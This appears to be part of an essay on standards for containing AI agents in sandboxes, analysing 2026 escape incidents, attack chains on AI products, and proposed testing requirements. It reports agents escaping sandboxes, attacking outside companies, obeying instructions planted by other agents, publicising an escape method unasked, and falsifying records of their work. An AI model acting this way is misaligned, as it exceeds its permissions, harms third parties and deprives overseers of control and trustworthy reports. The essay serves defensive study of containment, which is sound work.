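An audit also records the state of a system on one day. OpenAI warns that gaps can appear through human error or through several unrelated changes over days or weeks. As an invented example, suppose researchers make 500 changes a week to their test environments and one change in 1,000 opens a route out. A new route then appears about every two weeks. If only an annual audit closes them, 26 will be open by the time of the audit, and they will have been open for six months on average. A weekly test would cut that average to three or four days. OpenAI's thousands of researchers could easily make more than 500 changes a week.

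Requirements usually apply to one component at a time, but an attack may exploit several together. Willison (2026) describes an attack, discovered by Parameter Labs, on ChatGPT's previews of web pages. The previews ran in a sandbox inside the user's browser. A mathematics library on the surrounding page accepted messages from the sandbox, and the page's security policy allowed scripts from a few trusted sites, one of which would return code supplied by an attacker. Together, these weaknesses let an attacker read a signed-in user's private data once the user opened a shared link. A reviewer who checked only the sandbox or only the list of trusted sites could have missed the problem.

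Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Willison reports a test of Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether the agent's commands may run. The security researcher Johann Rehberger tricked Claude Code into starting a malicious program. In a few runs, Claude noticed the program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the command. Checking the agent and the classifier separately might not have revealed this conflict. But an assessor can't examine every combination by hand in an environment with 20 services, which has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

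Standards bodies also work more slowly than AI developers. NIST, the NSA and CISA published their practices in October, 100 days after agents reached the internet on 8 July. That is fast for official guidance, but the results of SandboxEscapeBench went out of date in about two months. The current revision of SP 800-53 and the part of IEC 62443 on separating networks are both more than five years old.

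Revising standards faster would not help when builders overlook existing advice. CoSAI describes a test of nine frontier models against a hardened sandbox with a gap in its system-call filter. The Linux documentation had warned about this mistake for a decade, but the builders made it anyway. Some of the models found the gap, then reached outside websites through the web features of the model service itself, the only connection the sandbox allowed. Newer generations of models tried more of the standard attacks but did not find the gap, which CoSAI thinks may be due to safety training. A sandbox that holds against the newest model may therefore still fail against an older one.

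Even a test with no escapes leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a model makes *n* independent attempts and never gets out, the highest escape rate *p* consistent with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 attempts without an escape, the true escape rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce about 100 escapes, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. It would take about 30,000 attempts without an escape to show that the expected number of escapes in 10,000 runs was no more than one.

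This limit applies only to the tested model with the same instructions, tools and time. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and instructions that customers get instead of the lighter ones used in research. A test with the customer settings could therefore make a research sandbox look far safer than it is. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed to reason for longer.

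The formula gives no information about a stronger model. This is a particular problem for self-improving systems, because their training runs are meant to produce stronger models. A sandbox may pass its test on the first day of a run and, by the last day, hold a model that the test never covered.

### Poor configuration or a deeper limit

Several security specialists blame the failures of 2026 on neglect. In his TechRadar column, the chief executive of Coder calls the escape a "red herring" and argues that events would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. Joshua Saxe, formerly Meta's technical lead for AI security, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew this could happen and did not take basic measures to prevent it. Docker's *17,600 Actions* treats the incident as a familiar question about how much authority to give a program that can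 run code, hold credentials and use the network.

These people have something to sell. Coder provides environments for running coding agents, Docker provides container software, and Saxe recently co-founded a security company. But most of the year's incidents support them. Models at Anthropic, Meta and Google attacked real companies from test environments that weren't supposed to have an internet connection but did. Green says this is not technically a defeat of a sandbox but is in a way worse. In September, OpenAI had left name lookups open. Even in July, a package server with no internet connection would have closed the route the agents took.

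The security researcher Thomas Ptacek went further in a comment that Willison quotes. He thought an open-weight model from 2025, given suitable hacking software, could have escaped in the same way, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had more secure sandboxes. He wrote this on 22 July, before OpenAI published the technical details. A 2025 model might well have managed the first message board, which required no software flaw, but it is less clear that it could have found several unknown flaws in a widely used commercial product.

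Trail of Bits has the best evidence that good configuration is not always enough. By the time of the agent's last escape, the researcher was running newly built virtual machine software that left out features he didn't need, which is more care than most operators take. The company concludes that ordinary virtual machines have "too much attack surface". It sells security work, so it has a commercial interest. It recommends fast updates, logging, active monitoring and giving agents as little access as possible, which is largely what the people who blame neglect recommend too.

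Green takes neither side completely. He agrees with the security specialists about neglect, arguing that the laboratories have contained their agents so badly that nobody can yet tell whether the models or the infrastructure are to blame. He thinks part of the problem is organisational. OpenAI's chief information security officer runs product security, but the escapes happened in research, and in August OpenAI was still writing its rules on who could stop a run.

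Green does not think repairing the sandboxes would be enough. Useful agents need information, and every channel that supplies it needs monitoring. People cannot read that much data, so other models have to do it. Operators then have to trust the monitoring model, which brings back the alignment question the sandbox was meant to avoid. Green cites the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, in which GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reviewing.

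Green calls sandboxes "a very small part of the solution", which seems too strong for agents in training. Three weeks after his post, OpenAI described an offline training environment, which suggests that these agents can do without many of the connections he expected them to need. His argument is stronger for agents that work for customers, because they have to read new email and visit live websites.

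Green's main worry is agents that obey the wrong person. In July, agents in separate sandboxes changed other agents' behavior by leaving instructions in the package server. He describes one agent that had judged an attack on Hugging Face "clearly unethical" but reversed that judgment after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. If personal AI assistants can pass instructions this way through email or shared documents, a malicious message could spread from one to the next, like a computer worm, without any agent leaving its sandbox.

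A shared processor cache can carry a signal, but a worm made of self-copying instructions needs a channel that carries text and a recipient that acts on it, so not every shared resource can spread one. Green says that nobody has yet seen such a worm in the wild, although OpenAI has published evidence that models will pass on self-copying instructions. Sandbox standards are a poor defence against these worms because the message arrives by a route the agent is supposed to use. It would be better to limit what an agent may do in response to text from an unknown sender.

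On the evidence so far, neglect explains most of the failures of 2026, and better configuration should come first because it is cheaper and quicker than solving alignment. But it is unlikely to be enough for the most capable models, given the Trail of Bits test and OpenAI's attacks on its own network. Outsiders can do little to check either point. James Mickens, who helped design Guillotine, says in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that the companies' explanations are plausible but the public cannot fully verify them or know whether anything is missing.

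### The case for standards

Standards still help because they make neglect visible. An assessor who visited OpenAI in June would probably have asked why so many runs shared one login and who had the authority to stop an evaluation. If OpenAI could not answer the second question, that alone would have been a finding, well before the attack on Hugging Face.

Requiring a record of decisions would also expose habits that no single incident reveals. Alderson quotes Anthropic's admission in August that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed flagged training environments as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use too long. If reviewers had to write down their reasons, an assessor could sample the dismissals and check how many were justified.

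Standards also set minimum requirements, which could include the basic connection check that the misconfigured tests lacked. A shared definition of "isolated" might have prevented the misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor Irregular. If their contract had required an isolated environment, and a standard had specified how to verify isolation, somebody would have been responsible for checking.

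Buyers could use the same definition to compare suppliers, and insurers could use it to set premiums. It would also give courts something more definite than a company's own description of its care. There is little evidence yet that any of them judge AI containment this way. To do so, they would need requirements precise enough for two assessors to reach the same verdict.

Mickens points out that a laboratory has good reason not to publish a detailed description of its sandbox, but that flaws are easier to find when more people look. An independent assessor could ease this problem by examining the details in confidence and publishing the result. However, managers may treat a certificate as a reason to stop looking for flaws, especially if it covers only the easy requirements.

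### What a stronger standard would specify

*Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as wanting contained systems with "limits we can test". For a containment standard, this means replacing "the system is isolated" with a claim that an experiment could refute. The requirements below are examples, and their numbers are illustrative.

| Feature | Example requirement |
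|---|---|
| Named capability | Test with a model at least as good at hacking as the one the sandbox will hold, with its safeguards off |
| Red-team budget | 300 attempts of 100 million tokens each, with access to the source code |
| Retesting | Automatic checks after every change, and the full test again after a new model, tool or connected service |
| Time to stop | Ten minutes from the first forbidden action until the last process ends |
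| Credentials | A separate login for each run, which expires when the run ends |
| Evidence | Logs that reveal any later alteration |

If the certificate names the model used in the test, the result clearly no longer applies when a laboratory wants to put a more capable model in the sandbox. For a model still in training, testers have to allow a margin because the finished model does not exist yet. They could give the test model more time than the model in training will have, or start it outside the sandbox, as OpenAI did. The standard could also require a new test whenever a checkpoint solves hacking problems that the test model could not.

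A fixed budget stops a company from claiming success after one quick attempt. The example budget is 30 billion tokens, well below the hundreds of billions that OpenAI used to attack its own network. If every attempt failed, the certificate could state that the escape rate could still be as high as 1%.

Testers could not repeat the full exercise after each of 500 weekly changes. They could run a short automatic check on every change, such as trying to reach an outside address, and keep the full exercise for larger changes.

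The time limit for stopping a run has to start at the forbidden action, because some actions never trigger an alert. CoSAI reports that an Anthropic researcher learned that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from a test sandbox when the model emailed him while he was in a park. A simulated user had asked it to escape and send a message, but it also posted details of its method on several public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic points out that the sandbox was separate from the systems that held the model's weights. Even so, a time limit that started at the first alert would have been useless here, because the researcher found out from the email.

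An assessor needs trustworthy logs to measure any of this. CoSAI distinguishes logs that are hard to alter from logs in which any alteration would show. Logs of the second kind can include in each record a hash of the previous one, so that if someone changes an old record, it no longer matches the hash in the next. This matters more for AI agents than for most software because OpenAI's models sometimes tried to falsify the records of their own work.

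Meeting these requirements would probably have exposed the weaknesses in OpenAI's package server. The company eventually reported a series of flaws in that software, so a well-funded red team would have had a good chance of finding at least one in June. A full retest after the repairs would have been much more demanding than the three failed attempts on 6 July. The 11 days of undetected internet access would have exceeded any reasonable time limit.

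A standard this specific would go out of date quickly, so its maintainers would have to keep the budgets and capability levels in an annex they could revise every few months. They would also have to decide who runs the tests. The model best suited to attacking a laboratory's sandbox is often the laboratory's own unreleased one. Laboratories can give outsiders access to such models, as Trail of Bits's preview access to GPT 5.6-Cyber shows. Without such access, assessors would have to test the sandbox with a weaker model than the one it was built to hold, or let the laboratory run the tests itself.
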